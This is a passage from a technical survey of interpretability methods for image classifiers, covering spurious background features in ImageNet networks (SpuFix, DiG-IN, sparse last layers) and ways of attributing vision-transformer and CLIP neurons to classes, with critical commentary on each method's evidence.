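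For each class, the researchers made pictures for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten that scored highest. One researcher looked at these pictures, along with training photographs and Grad-CAM maps, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then checked the choices, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes. That is fewer than the 630 pairs in the extended Salient ImageNet, but the criteria were stricter and the networks differed.

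### Feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class when the object is absent. To test this on real photographs, they sorted the nine million images in the OpenImages collection by α and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept only the images that lacked the object and that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 and 179 images for each cue they illustrated. All four networks labelled photographs of feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas.

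Some of these errors are worse than others. "Bird feeder" isn't one of the 1,000 classes, so a network shown an empty feeder has no correct label to choose, and "hummingbird" may be a reasonable guess. But "bee" is a class, and the networks also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds. Similarly, a jet of water can cause a network to label a fountain as a "fireboat", though both are classes.

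Neuhaus and colleagues built a broader test, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Each photograph shows the feature without the class object. They score a network by how well the probability it gives the class separates these photographs from real examples of the class. A score of 1 means every real example gets a higher probability than every photograph without the object, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

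They also propose SpuFix, a repair that requires no retraining. It replaces a spurious component's α with zero whenever α is positive. To apply it to other networks, they first find the direction that varies most closely with α over the training photographs of the class.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with SpuFix | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
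| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes. Pretraining on it reduced the problem, but the flagpole and bookshop classes remained strongly affected.

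The low scores exaggerate how often a typical feeder fools a network, because the test included only photographs that at least two of four classifiers, one of them the robust network, had already got wrong. *Corner Cases* (2025) also cites a finding that adversarial training, which makes networks robust, increases reliance on spurious features. The networks that produce the clearest pictures of background cues may therefore depend on those cues more than ordinary networks do. Ordinary networks have the problem too, since those in the table also score well below 1.

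SpuFix helps robust networks most. It raised the score of Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50 from 0.651 to 0.764, nearly as large a gain as on the network in which Neuhaus and colleagues found the components. On ordinary networks the gains are small. SpuFix limits the cue's effect but does not remove it. In the example with two neurons, it lowers the logit from 12 to 5 (leaving out the bias), which still includes the average contribution of feeders in the training photographs. A photograph of a hummingbird without a feeder has a negative α, which SpuFix does not change, so the network still gives it a lower score than a photograph with an average amount of feeder.

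### The fiddler crab and the sand

If a neuron supports a class through the background, changing only the background should change the prediction. A tool called DiG-IN makes such edits with a diffusion model. It finds a starting noise from which the model redraws a given photograph, then adjusts that noise and the model's text input to raise or lower one neuron. To keep the object intact, it penalises changes inside a mask S that covers the object. In simplified form, the program maximises

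±a(x) − λ × ‖S × (x − x₀)‖²

where x₀ is the original photograph, and the sign is plus to raise the activation a and minus to lower it.

One example is neuron 870, which Salient ImageNet marks as spurious for "fiddler crab". Raising its activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The table gives the neuron's activation and the probability of "fiddler crab" for two photographs. The last row shows the older way of raising a neuron's activation, which Singla and Feizi used to make their altered copies.

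| Version | Activation, photo 1 | Probability, photo 1 | Activation, photo 2 | Probability, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.24 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| Neuron raised | 5.74 | 0.99 | 3.10 | 0.95 |
| Neuron lowered | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Neuron raised, older method | 9.76 | 0.00 | 10.06 | 0.00 |

The crab looks almost the same in the first three versions, but the network no longer recognises it without sand. A neuron for dry grass had a similar effect on "prairie chicken", whose probability fell from 0.87 to 0.01 in one photograph. In the last row, the crab neuron fires most strongly, but the network no longer predicts the class because the method fills the image with artificial patterns that also affect other neurons.

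DiG-IN concludes that sand is probably a harmful feature, one that triggers the class without the crab. These photographs don't show that, because every version contains a crab, and a network that needed both the crab and the sand would give the same results. The edit also replaces the sand with a new background, which could cause part of the drop by supporting other classes.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that a background can be enough to support a class. They started with photographs of other classes and raised one of Neuhaus and colleagues' components for "great white shark". This changed the surface of the water without adding any part of a shark. The probability of a shark rose from 0.02 to 0.29 on a photograph of a fireboat and from 0.09 to 0.41 on one of an alligator, and "great white shark" became the top class in both. Raising a component for "fireboat" increased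 that class's probability from 0.00 to 0.97 on a photograph of a grey whale. These selected examples show that such cues can be sufficient, but they don't establish how often this happens.

### Last layers with fewer weights

In an ordinary last layer, the five neurons that a person inspects are only a small part of the evidence for a class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the rest of the network fixed and refitted the last layer so that most of its weights became zero. The new weights minimise

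prediction error + λ × Σ [ (1 − r)/2 × w² + r × |w| ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and r, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two terms. The pull of w² towards zero fades as a weight shrinks, but the pull of |w| stays constant, so a weight that helps too little ends up at exactly zero. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 neurons per class were enough, instead of 2,048.

Making the final layer sparse lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, but a short list of neurons then described the network much better. Wong and colleagues showed this by keeping or removing the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class.

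| Last layer | All neurons | Top ten only | All except the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

The network with the ordinary layer remained fairly accurate without its ten most important neurons. Removing a spurious neuron from such a network may therefore have little effect, because many smaller weights can carry the same cue.

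To test whether people can understand the links between neurons and classes, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five neurons that support a class, with pictures and weights but without the class name. The workers then chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Had they known the class was "quill", they could have picked the photograph of a quill without using the neurons. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

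To find spurious features, Wong and colleagues showed workers photographs from two classes that activate the same neuron, because photographs from one class share many patterns and a second class helps rule some out. Workers linked water to "snorkel" and chain-link fences to "ballplayer". When the researchers edited water or a fence into other photographs, the sparse network's prediction changed to the linked class, and in some cases the original network's did too.

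The sparse layer also helped explain mistakes. More than 30% of them could each be corrected by setting a single neuron to zero. Workers saw that neuron's pattern in about 71% of these misclassified photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen neuron. A neuron for red tips caused one misclassification involving maracas.

*QPM* (2025) gives every class the same small number of features, so that a reader can compare classes directly. Its Rottweiler class, for instance, shares two features with the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. Each feature either counts towards a class or doesn't, with no weights in between. A short list is easy to read only if each feature on it means one thing, but *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these features are still polysemantic, on ImageNet as well as on smaller datasets.

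Norrenbrock and colleagues split each feature by recording which of the network's ReLUs are active when the feature fires, then grouping photographs with similar records. Each class then gets only the part of the feature that applies to it. They tested this on a mixture of bird and car photographs, where a network had learned features that served both. The method separated every shared feature into bird and car parts without labels for the two groups.

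The split also improved predictions on ImageNet. When Norrenbrock and colleagues had the network list enough candidate classes to include the right one 88% of the time, the lists were 34% shorter than before the split. This suggests that the split removed false support for unrelated classes. Someone still has to inspect the parts to see whether the remaining support comes from objects or backgrounds.

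### Searches since 2025

Several recent methods are designed to reduce the human labour. *NeuronTune* (2025) scores how spurious a neuron is for a class from its activations and the network's right and wrong predictions. It uses separate data with varied features that the network has not seen, where a bad cue is more likely to cause errors. This should reduce the weakness of relying on errors, which Singla and Feizi wanted to avoid. *NeuronTune* also states that neurons generally mix core and spurious patterns, so a high score doesn't mean that a neuron responds only to the background.

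Automatic descriptions cannot yet safely replace the crowd workers. *LINE* (2026) names neurons using a language model and compares its labels with those of an earlier method, DEXTER, on neurons from Salient ImageNet. *LINE* labels neuron 1067 "golfcart", while DEXTER labels it "tractor". If the class were golf cart, the neuron would seem core under the first label and spurious under the second.

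*UNBOX* (2026) refines text prompts for an image generator until the classifier gives the generated images a high probability for a class, then examines what those images have in common. For "baseball player", the images mostly showed cues for outdoor sports in general. The method works on classifiers whose weights are secret, but it doesn't use neurons, so it can't attribute a cue to one.

*UNBOX* also found that vision transformers rely on scenes more than other networks. Its evidence is a set of examples, and Neuhaus and colleagues' scores don't show such a pattern. Of the networks trained only on ImageNet, their ViT-B did better than the convolutional ConvNeXt-L. How a network was trained may matter more than its type. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that, for certain classes, several transformers relied strongly on cues outside the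 object, including watermarks, in many photographs. When several networks share a cue, it probably comes from the training photographs.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people inspect features from sparse autoencoders and edit those that carry a spurious cue. So background cues are still a problem in recent ImageNet classifiers, and most methods for removing them need a person to choose the targets. According to *Corner Cases*, researchers know less about how well such repairs work when the object's size and position change.

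### When is a background cue legitimate?

None of these methods alone can determine whether a network should use a cue. Singla and Feizi define a spurious feature as something that tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it. By that definition, water is spurious for a fish. But Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to recognise things. A blurred shape under water is more likely to be a fish than the same shape in a tree.

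The right weight for water depends on where the network will be used. Suppose water appears in 60% of photographs of a certain fish and 5% of all other photographs. If the other cues are independent, seeing water should multiply the odds of that fish by 12, which means adding ln 12, or about 2.5, to its logit relative to the others. On a fishmonger's website, where water is equally rare in all kinds of photographs, the right amount to add is zero. A neuron that adds 2.5 has the same picture, weight and contribution map in both settings, so these can't be used to tell whether 2.5 is the right amount.

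*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) proposes asking whether the cue has a causal connection to the class. This test works well for a watermark, which is unrelated to the photographed object. It is less helpful for eucalyptus trees as a cue for koalas, because koalas live in them for good reason, yet a photograph of the trees alone does not show a koala.

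Neuhaus and colleagues' test for harmful features avoids part of this problem, because a photograph without a koala should not get a high koala score even if the tree is a natural setting for one. But the test still requires someone to decide what counts as part of the object. Their harmful cues include the storefront for "bookshop" and the American flag for "flagpole". A storefront is arguably part of a bookshop, so whether it is a mistake to classify a photograph of one as "bookshop" depends on what the label is supposed to mean.

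Some cues have no specific place in the image to highlight, so workers never judge them. Singla and Feizi say that their heat maps and altered photographs might not reveal signals such as gender and race. A worker who sees a highlighted face would probably call it part of the person, even if the neuron responds to the person's gender.

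## Vision transformers: projecting neurons onto classes

Each channel in ResNet-50's last block has a fixed weight to every class, because only averaging and a weighted sum follow it. Something similar holds for every layer of a vision transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, from which the network finally computes the class scores, so multiplying any neuron's output by a class's weights gives a number for that neuron and class. But later layers also take the running sum as input, and a neuron may affect the class mostly through them.

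### A running sum

ViT-B/32 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 patches and turns each into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token, which starts the same for every image. Each of the network's 12 blocks adds to all 50 tokens twice, first with an attention layer and then with an MLP. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the network normalises the class token and computes its dot product with one vector per class, which gives the logits.

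The neurons in this section are mostly the hidden units of the MLPs. Each has input weights, which determine what it fires for, and an output vector v. When its activation is a, it adds a × v to the token.

### Direct logit attribution

Let x be the class token after the last block and e_c the vector for class c. Because x is a sum, its dot product with e_c is also a sum, with one term for everything that any layer added. Without the normalisation, neuron k would contribute a_k × (v_k · e_c) to the logit.

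The normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, then multiplies by learned weights γ and adds learned constants β:

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ)/s + β

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each neuron's share of μ can be subtracted from its own output vector. This gives

contribution to logit_c = a_k × (v_k − mean(v_k)) · (γ × e_c) / s

This calculation is called direct logit attribution. The weights determine everything in the formula except a_k and s. If we hold s at its value for the image, the contributions of all neurons, attention layers, biases and the starting token add up exactly to the logit.

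However, s depends on the whole token, so removing a neuron changes s. Suppose a neuron's term is 2.4 before the division, all the other terms sum to 4.0, and s is 2. The logit is 3.2, and the neuron's contribution is 1.2. If s falls to 1.6 without the neuron, the logit becomes 4.0/1.6 = 2.5, a drop of 0.7 rather than 1.2.

A neuron's contribution to a class logit means more when compared with its contribution to a rival class. Replacing e_c with the "boat" class vector minus the "tram" class vector gives the contribution to "boat" minus "tram". The sign of the activation also needs checking, because most vision transformers use GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, and its output can be negative, as low as about −0.17.

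A neuron contributes directly to a class only through what it adds to the class token, because the network predicts the class from that token alone. When a wheel detector fires on the patch showing a wheel, its direct contribution is zero, whatever its output vector. That activation can affect the prediction only if a later attention layer carries the neuron's output to the class token.

### The logit lens

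The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the class vectors to a token partway through the network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if later layers added nothing to the residual stream.

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) applied the method to every patch of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. In the final layer, the cat patches gave "cat" and the toilet patches gave "toilet", although training had used only the class token for classification. In a layer-by-layer reading, the first animal class to appear was a dog, just before block 9, and the cat appeared just before block 10. Other readings were worse, such as "bagel" for the middle of a green apple. Only 1,000 classes are available, so every patch gets one of those names even if none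 fits.

Early readings can mislead in two ways. A high-ranking class may disappear because later layers overwrite it, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out for language models. The token may also contain useful information that doesn't show up when it is projected onto the class vectors. Suppose block 3 writes "fur" in a direction perpendicular to every class vector, and a neuron in block 9 uses it to add "cat". The logit lens shows no effect from the fur signal before block 9, even though the prediction depends on it.

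The tuned lens corrects for this by training a separate translation for each layer, so that the layer's reading matches the final output as closely as possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens often reveals factual information in language models much earlier than the ordinary lens does. But a trained translation may use information that the network itself does not use.

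A change in the layer where a class first appears is therefore hard to interpret. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/16 further on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. After this training, the correct class ranked first in the logit lens at an earlier layer on average. Gao and colleagues suggest that the network now recognises blurred images earlier. The training may instead have changed only how early the token takes a form that the class vectors can decode.

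### Neurons in class embedding space

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the class vectors to both tokens and the output vectors of neurons. They studied seven vision transformers, using five photographs per class.

Vilas and colleagues measured each token's class identifiability, which is 1 if the correct class has the highest logit and falls towards 0 as its rank gets worse. If the correct class ranks third out of 1,000, the score is 0.998. In the last block of ViT-B/32, 60.7% of the image tokens ranked the correct class first. At least one token did so in 95.6% of the photographs, although the network classified only 81.7% correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that misclassified photographs still contain information about the right class. This is plausible, but a photograph counts towards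 the 95.6% if just one of its 49 image tokens ranks the correct class first.

The image tokens depend heavily on one another. Blocking attention between them cut the share that ranked the correct class first from 60.7% to 0.12%. Blocking attention from image tokens to the class token made no difference. With the tokens that showed the object removed, 38.7% of the background tokens still ranked the correct class first, down from 56.2%. This fits the evidence that classifiers recognise objects partly by their surroundings.

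To link neurons to classes, Vilas and colleagues scaled the neurons' output vectors and the class vectors to the same length and computed their dot products. For each class, they called the highest dot product among a layer's neurons the class-value agreement score. In deeper blocks, these scores were well above those of an untrained network, and they were higher in MLPs than in attention layers. The table lists some neurons from the eleventh of 12 MLPs, with the classes that best match their output vectors.

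| Network | Neuron | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| ViT-B/32 | 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
| ViT-B/16 | 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

These lists come from the weights alone. Neuron 2 may respond to water, but someone would have to look at what activates it to find out. It is even less clear why a neuron supports both small furry animals and catamarans. Vilas and colleagues describe which classes the neurons support and leave what the neurons detect to future work.

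They checked whether neurons that support the correct class fire on photographs. For each token, they took the layer's five most active neurons and tested whether the correct class ranked among the top five for their output vectors. The share of tokens that passed this test peaked in the MLPs just before the last one. In six of the seven networks, the share there was significantly higher for correctly classified photographs than for misclassified ones. This is a correlation, because they did not remove any neurons.

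The peak comes before the last block because no attention layer follows the last MLP, so what that MLP adds to the image tokens can't reach the class token. What it adds to the class token itself still affects the prediction. The exception was a network that averages its image tokens instead of using a class token. Its last MLP can affect the prediction from every patch, and direct logit attribution would give a signed contribution map like those for ResNet-50's last block. But few output vectors in that network resembled a class vector, perhaps because it spreads each class over many neurons.

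For the other networks, the projection leaves out the attention step between an image patch and the class token. When a neuron in the eleventh MLP fires on a patch, its output vector reaches the class token through the attention layer in block 12, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights. The resulting vector may favour different classes from the original.

Vilas and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called probes, on each layer's tokens. The probes identified the class more accurately than the class vectors did in some layers, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision. This is some evidence for the concern about the tuned lens, since both methods train a new way of reading the tokens.

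### Neurons in CLIP: the route through attention

CLIP turns an image and a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" into vectors, and picks the class whose phrase vector is most similar to the image vector. Because it has no fixed list of classes, researchers can compare a neuron's output with any text, not just with 1,000 class names.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that neurons' direct contributions to the output are uninformative. In earlier work, they had found that CLIP's MLPs add nearly the same thing directly to the output for every image. A constant contribution can favour a class, but it can't explain why two images get different labels.

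They measured what they call the second-order effect, which passes from a neuron through the later attention layers and then straight to the output. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head h takes a weighted average of the tokens, with weights t_hi for the class token's attention to token i, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix W_h. If the neuron has activation a_i on token i and output vector v, its second-order effect is

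φ = Σ_h Σ_i (a_i × t_hi) × (P W_h v)

where the first sum runs over the heads in all later layers, and P is the matrix that converts the class token into CLIP's output. (The full version also includes the normalisations.) The first bracket depends on the image, and the second depends only on the weights.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on each of three patches, and the class token attends to them with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The attention-weighted activations add up to 0.8. If the dot product of P W_h v with the text vector for "yacht" is 1.5, the neuron adds 1.2 to the match with "yacht" through this head. The third patch contributes nothing because its attention weight is 0, even though the neuron fires equally strongly there.

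Gandelsman and colleagues tested the measure on a 12-layer CLIP model by replacing each neuron's second-order effect with its average over a dataset. ImageNet accuracy fell most when they did this in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron's effect was large on fewer than 2% of images, and replacing it on the rest changed little. Each neuron's effect also always pointed in roughly one direction, so they could describe the neuron by a single vector r.

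In layer 9, averaging out the second-order effects of all neurons lowered accuracy to 29.6%. Averaging the neurons' activations lowered it only to 52.3%, even though this affects every route to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing neurons. Later layers can't compensate when only the second-order effects change, because the experiment subtracts those effects at the output. Another possible reason is that a neuron's other routes partly oppose its second-order effect. Either way, the 29.6% measures how much of the normal result passes through this route rather than how necessary the neurons are.

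### Describing and drawing the effect

To describe a neuron in words, Gandelsman and colleagues approximate its vector r as a weighted sum of a few text vectors:

r ≈ Σ_j g_j × t_j

An algorithm picks the texts t_j from a large pool, either common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. One neuron's main words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top photographs included both cars and boats. The weights g_j can be negative, as in another neuron that had positive weights for falling snowflakes and a negative weight for a bucket on a construction site. Four texts give only a rough idea of a neuron. When the researchers replaced every r in a layer with its approximation, they needed 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to its original level.

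They used the descriptions to make pictures that fool CLIP. To get a dog classified as a deer, they found the 100 neurons that most affect the difference between the two classes and collected the words that describe them. A language model combined these words into scenes with a dog, and an image generator drew the scenes. On average, 22.7 of 100 such pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons and 3.3 when they were the words closest to the difference between the classes. For four other pairs of classes, the rate was between 5% and 8%, which was also higher than with either alternative. The words therefore contain some information about the neurons' effect on the class, though they usually aren't enough to change CLIP's classification.

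The measure leaves out two other indirect routes. A neuron can change where later heads attend, and can activate or suppress later neurons.

Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, draw a component's effect instead of describing it. They used a CLIP model whose output a diffusion model can turn into an image. Feeding an attention head's output straight into the diffusion model mostly gave similar pictures that had little to do with the photograph. They therefore start from the network's activations on random noise, and move one head's output far in the direction of its value on the photograph:

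new output = noise output + 100 × (photograph output − noise output)

The method keeps all later heads and MLPs at their values on noise, so the picture shows only the head's direct effect. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to change the network's output more, though removing some of them had little effect. Unlike feature visualisation, which shows what drives a component, these pictures show what the component adds to the output. The diffusion model may add details that do not come from the head.

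### Filling in a notch: the BEiT study

A component can be important even if its direct contribution is small. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, March 2026) illustrates this in BEiT, a vision transformer that learns to fill in hidden patches. For each hidden patch, BEiT chooses from a fixed codebook of visual tokens rather than from object classes. Each token represents a small piece of image.

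They drew 10,000 darts, which are four-sided shapes with a notch like an arrowhead's, and hid the notch. BEiT could fill it in and complete a triangle, or leave it open. Normally, it completed the triangle. For each component with output o, the researchers computed

attribution = o · (vectors for filled-in tokens) − o · (vectors for open tokens)

This is direct logit attribution for a difference between two groups of outputs. A positive value favours the triangle.

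In the residual stream, the difference stayed near zero until the last layer and then rose sharply. Arnold and Gröbner take this to mean that the two completions compete until the end, but there could also be an earlier preference that the codebook vectors can't detect. In the first layer, one attention head consistently favoured the triangle, but too weakly to decide the outcome by itself. Later heads pushed in both directions.

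Nevertheless, multiplying that head's output by 0.3 shifted BEiT's predictions towards the open notch. Almost all of the network comes after this head, so its influence must pass mainly through later layers. The head would have seemed almost irrelevant under direct attribution alone.

Arnold and Gröbner's conclusion that the head favours convex shapes is less certain. The filled-in tokens were black and the open ones white, so a head that favours black would get the same attribution. Repeating the test with white darts on black would separate the two explanations. The researchers also tried several heads, each with multipliers from −2 to 2, but describe the result for only this one. They acknowledge that they tested a single model on artificial shapes.

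### One neuron per layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a set of neurons, one from each MLP, that together have a large effect on the prediction. They did this partly because, when they scored neurons individually in two transformers with nearly the same design, the important ones lay in almost opposite layers. The two networks differed in their first stage of training, so where the important neurons are may depend on training as well as design.

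Their method raises the activations of all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values, as integrated gradients would. Writing p for the probability of the correct class, the joint score is

score = (Σ_k a_k) × (average over the steps of Σ_k ∂p/∂a_k)

The search starts with the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer, then moves layer by layer, each time adding the neuron that raises the joint score most.

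The score isn't the change in probability that the neurons cause. Integrated gradients would multiply each activation by its own gradient, but this formula multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 and constant gradients of 0.1 and −0.1. Together they raise the probability by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, but their score is 4 × 0 = 0. For one network, the average score was 1.0086, which is impossible for a change in probability.

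The interventions are better evidence. Wang and colleagues found a path for each photograph, then set its neurons to zero or doubled them.

| Network | Accuracy change, neurons set to zero | Accuracy change, neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −2.40% | +2.04% |
| ViT-B/32 | −3.81% | +3.06% |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.28% | +5.02% |
| MAE-B/16 | −26.50% | +7.28% |

Choosing the most active neuron in each layer had much less effect. In ViT-B/16, setting those neurons to zero changed accuracy by only 0.07%. So activation is a poor guide to influence in transformers too. The gains from doubling can't be used to improve a classifier, because choosing the neurons requires knowing the correct class.

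Similar classes tended to have similar paths. Despite the term "path", the method doesn't require each neuron to feed the next, so twelve neurons that affected the class independently could also get a high score.

### Linking features up to the class

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures the links between layers. It replaces the residual stream in each layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. In every layer, people judged these features easier to interpret than individual neurons. Features in early layers were often tied to single patches, such as one that detected an L-shaped corner only when the corner fell neatly within a patch. Features in later layers were more general, such as one for the foreheads of various animals.

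For an earlier feature u and a feature d in the next layer, the importance of the link is

I(u → d) = (effect of d on the logit) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u₀)

where both effects are gradients, and u₀ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The logit is centred by subtracting the mean over all classes. Suppose a wheel feature is 2 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a freight car feature, and each unit of that adds 1.2 to the logit. The link's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2.

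The program starts with the most important features in the last layer, finds the features in the preceding layer that contribute most to them, and repeats this back to the first layer. The result is called a circuit. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit's early layers contained mainly features for green. A feature for round shapes appeared in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The Granny Smith feature would be easy to find by direct projection, but the features for green would not.

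To test the circuits, the researchers kept a circuit's features, set the others to their medians, and measured how much of the logit remained. On this scale, 0% is no better than keeping no features, and 100% is as good as the full network.

| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

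The "neurons" here are individual entries of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP. The percentages are averages over circuits of many sizes, so 94.1% doesn't apply to the apple circuit, which has only three features per layer.

The high scores also depend on correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Without this correction, the feature circuits scored 74.2% for ViT. In a separate test of the links between features, removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activations of its later features by 54.5% on average in ViT, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

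In one circuit, graffiti, container and wheel features fed into a feature for freight cars. The researchers took one photograph from each of seven classes with a known spurious cue and removed the feature for that cue, such as graffiti. The network's score for telling real examples from photographs showing only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. SpuFix reached 0.917 on the same classes, but it needs all the training photographs of a class.

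The circuits treat each block as a single step, so they don't show whether a link runs through attention or an MLP. They also average each feature over all tokens. A reader can see that graffiti contributed to "freight car", but not which patch it was on or how its effect reached the class token.

### When the direct projection is enough

Direct projection works well for the last MLP's neurons on the class token. Only the normalisation follows them, so the only error comes from holding s fixed. One block earlier, direct projection is still a reasonable guide to which classes a neuron favours if the last attention layer and MLP don't change the neuron's output much. When a neuron fires on an image patch, its output should be multiplied by the attention weights and the heads' matrices before it is compared with a class. In CLIP, projecting through attention in this way shows far more about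 neurons than direct projection does.

In early layers, a neuron with a direct contribution near zero may still affect the answer. Cirillo and colleagues repeated their experiment with the rain and vacuum cleaner recordings on each MLP in the network separately. Copying the output of any one of the first three MLPs from the vacuum cleaner run changed the answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner". At least nine blocks follow each of these MLPs, and most of the effect probably passes through those later blocks.

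One can measure how much the later layers matter for a particular neuron by removing its output in two ways. The first subtracts the output from the final sum and leaves everything else unchanged. The second removes it at the neuron's own layer and recomputes the later layers. If the logit difference falls by 1.2 with the first method and 1.1 with the second, the direct projection describes the neuron's effect on that image fairly well. If it falls by 0.1 and 2.0, nearly all the influence is indirect. If it falls by 1.2 and 0.1, later layers may have compensated for the loss, or the neuron's indirect effects may normally oppose its direct one.

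## Testing the claim by editing images and removing neurons

Researchers can separately test the two parts of the claim "this neuron detects pattern P and thereby supports class C". They change the image and measure the neuron's activation to see whether it fires for P. They then test whether class C depends on the neuron by changing the neuron and measuring the effect on the class.

A claim can pass one test and fail the other. A neuron may respond reliably to snow even though the later layers don't use its output. Or removing a neuron labelled "snow" may stop the network from recognising ski resorts, even though the neuron responds to any bright, smooth surface.

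A neuron can pass both tests even when the claim is false. Suppose it fires for both snow and dogs, and removing it makes the network worse at recognising huskies. The neuron does detect snow, and the network does use it to recognise huskies, but it may help only because it fires for dogs.

### Removing the object from the photograph

*LINE* labels neurons by trial and error. A language model proposes a phrase, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the phrase's score is the neuron's mean activation on those pictures. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another phrase, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, the best starting phrase was "pool table", with a score of 0.88. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later phrase scored higher.

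A picture of weightlifting also contains benches, mirrors and people, so a high score doesn't show which of them the neuron responds to. *LINE* therefore adds a test that uses an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a real photograph that strongly activates the neuron. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the neuron with that label fell to nearly zero.

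The editor sometimes leaves the object in place or alters something else, so a person has to inspect the results. The edited picture may also have a different resolution from the original, which can lower the activation by itself. Because the test uses photographs on which the neuron fires strongly, almost any change to them is likely to lower its activation. Removing another object of similar size from the same photograph would be a useful control.

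### Drawing the pattern from a description

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use new pictures to check labels that came from photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations is at least ten times the median. For each one, collect the 20 photographs that activate it most.
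2. Crop each photograph to the region where the neuron fires, and sort the crops into groups that look alike.
3. For each group, use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting phrases from a fixed list.
4. Have an image generator draw pictures of each phrase, and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the real photographs do.

The activation rate is the share of successful pictures. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the descriptions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" fitted the photographs about equally well. The test separated them, with an activation rate of 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat.

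For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods they tested. Both are far above the 1% expected from a randomly chosen photograph. But the comparison favors the new method, because its verification step discards every phrase whose rate is below the mean, then recalculates the mean. If five phrases had rates of 20%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%, the mean would rise from 65% to 85% even though no description had improved. Without this step the method scored 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%.

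Ji and colleagues say the first step's selection is meant to leave out neurons that contribute nothing useful to the network's decisions. The ratio can't show which neurons these are, since it uses only activations.

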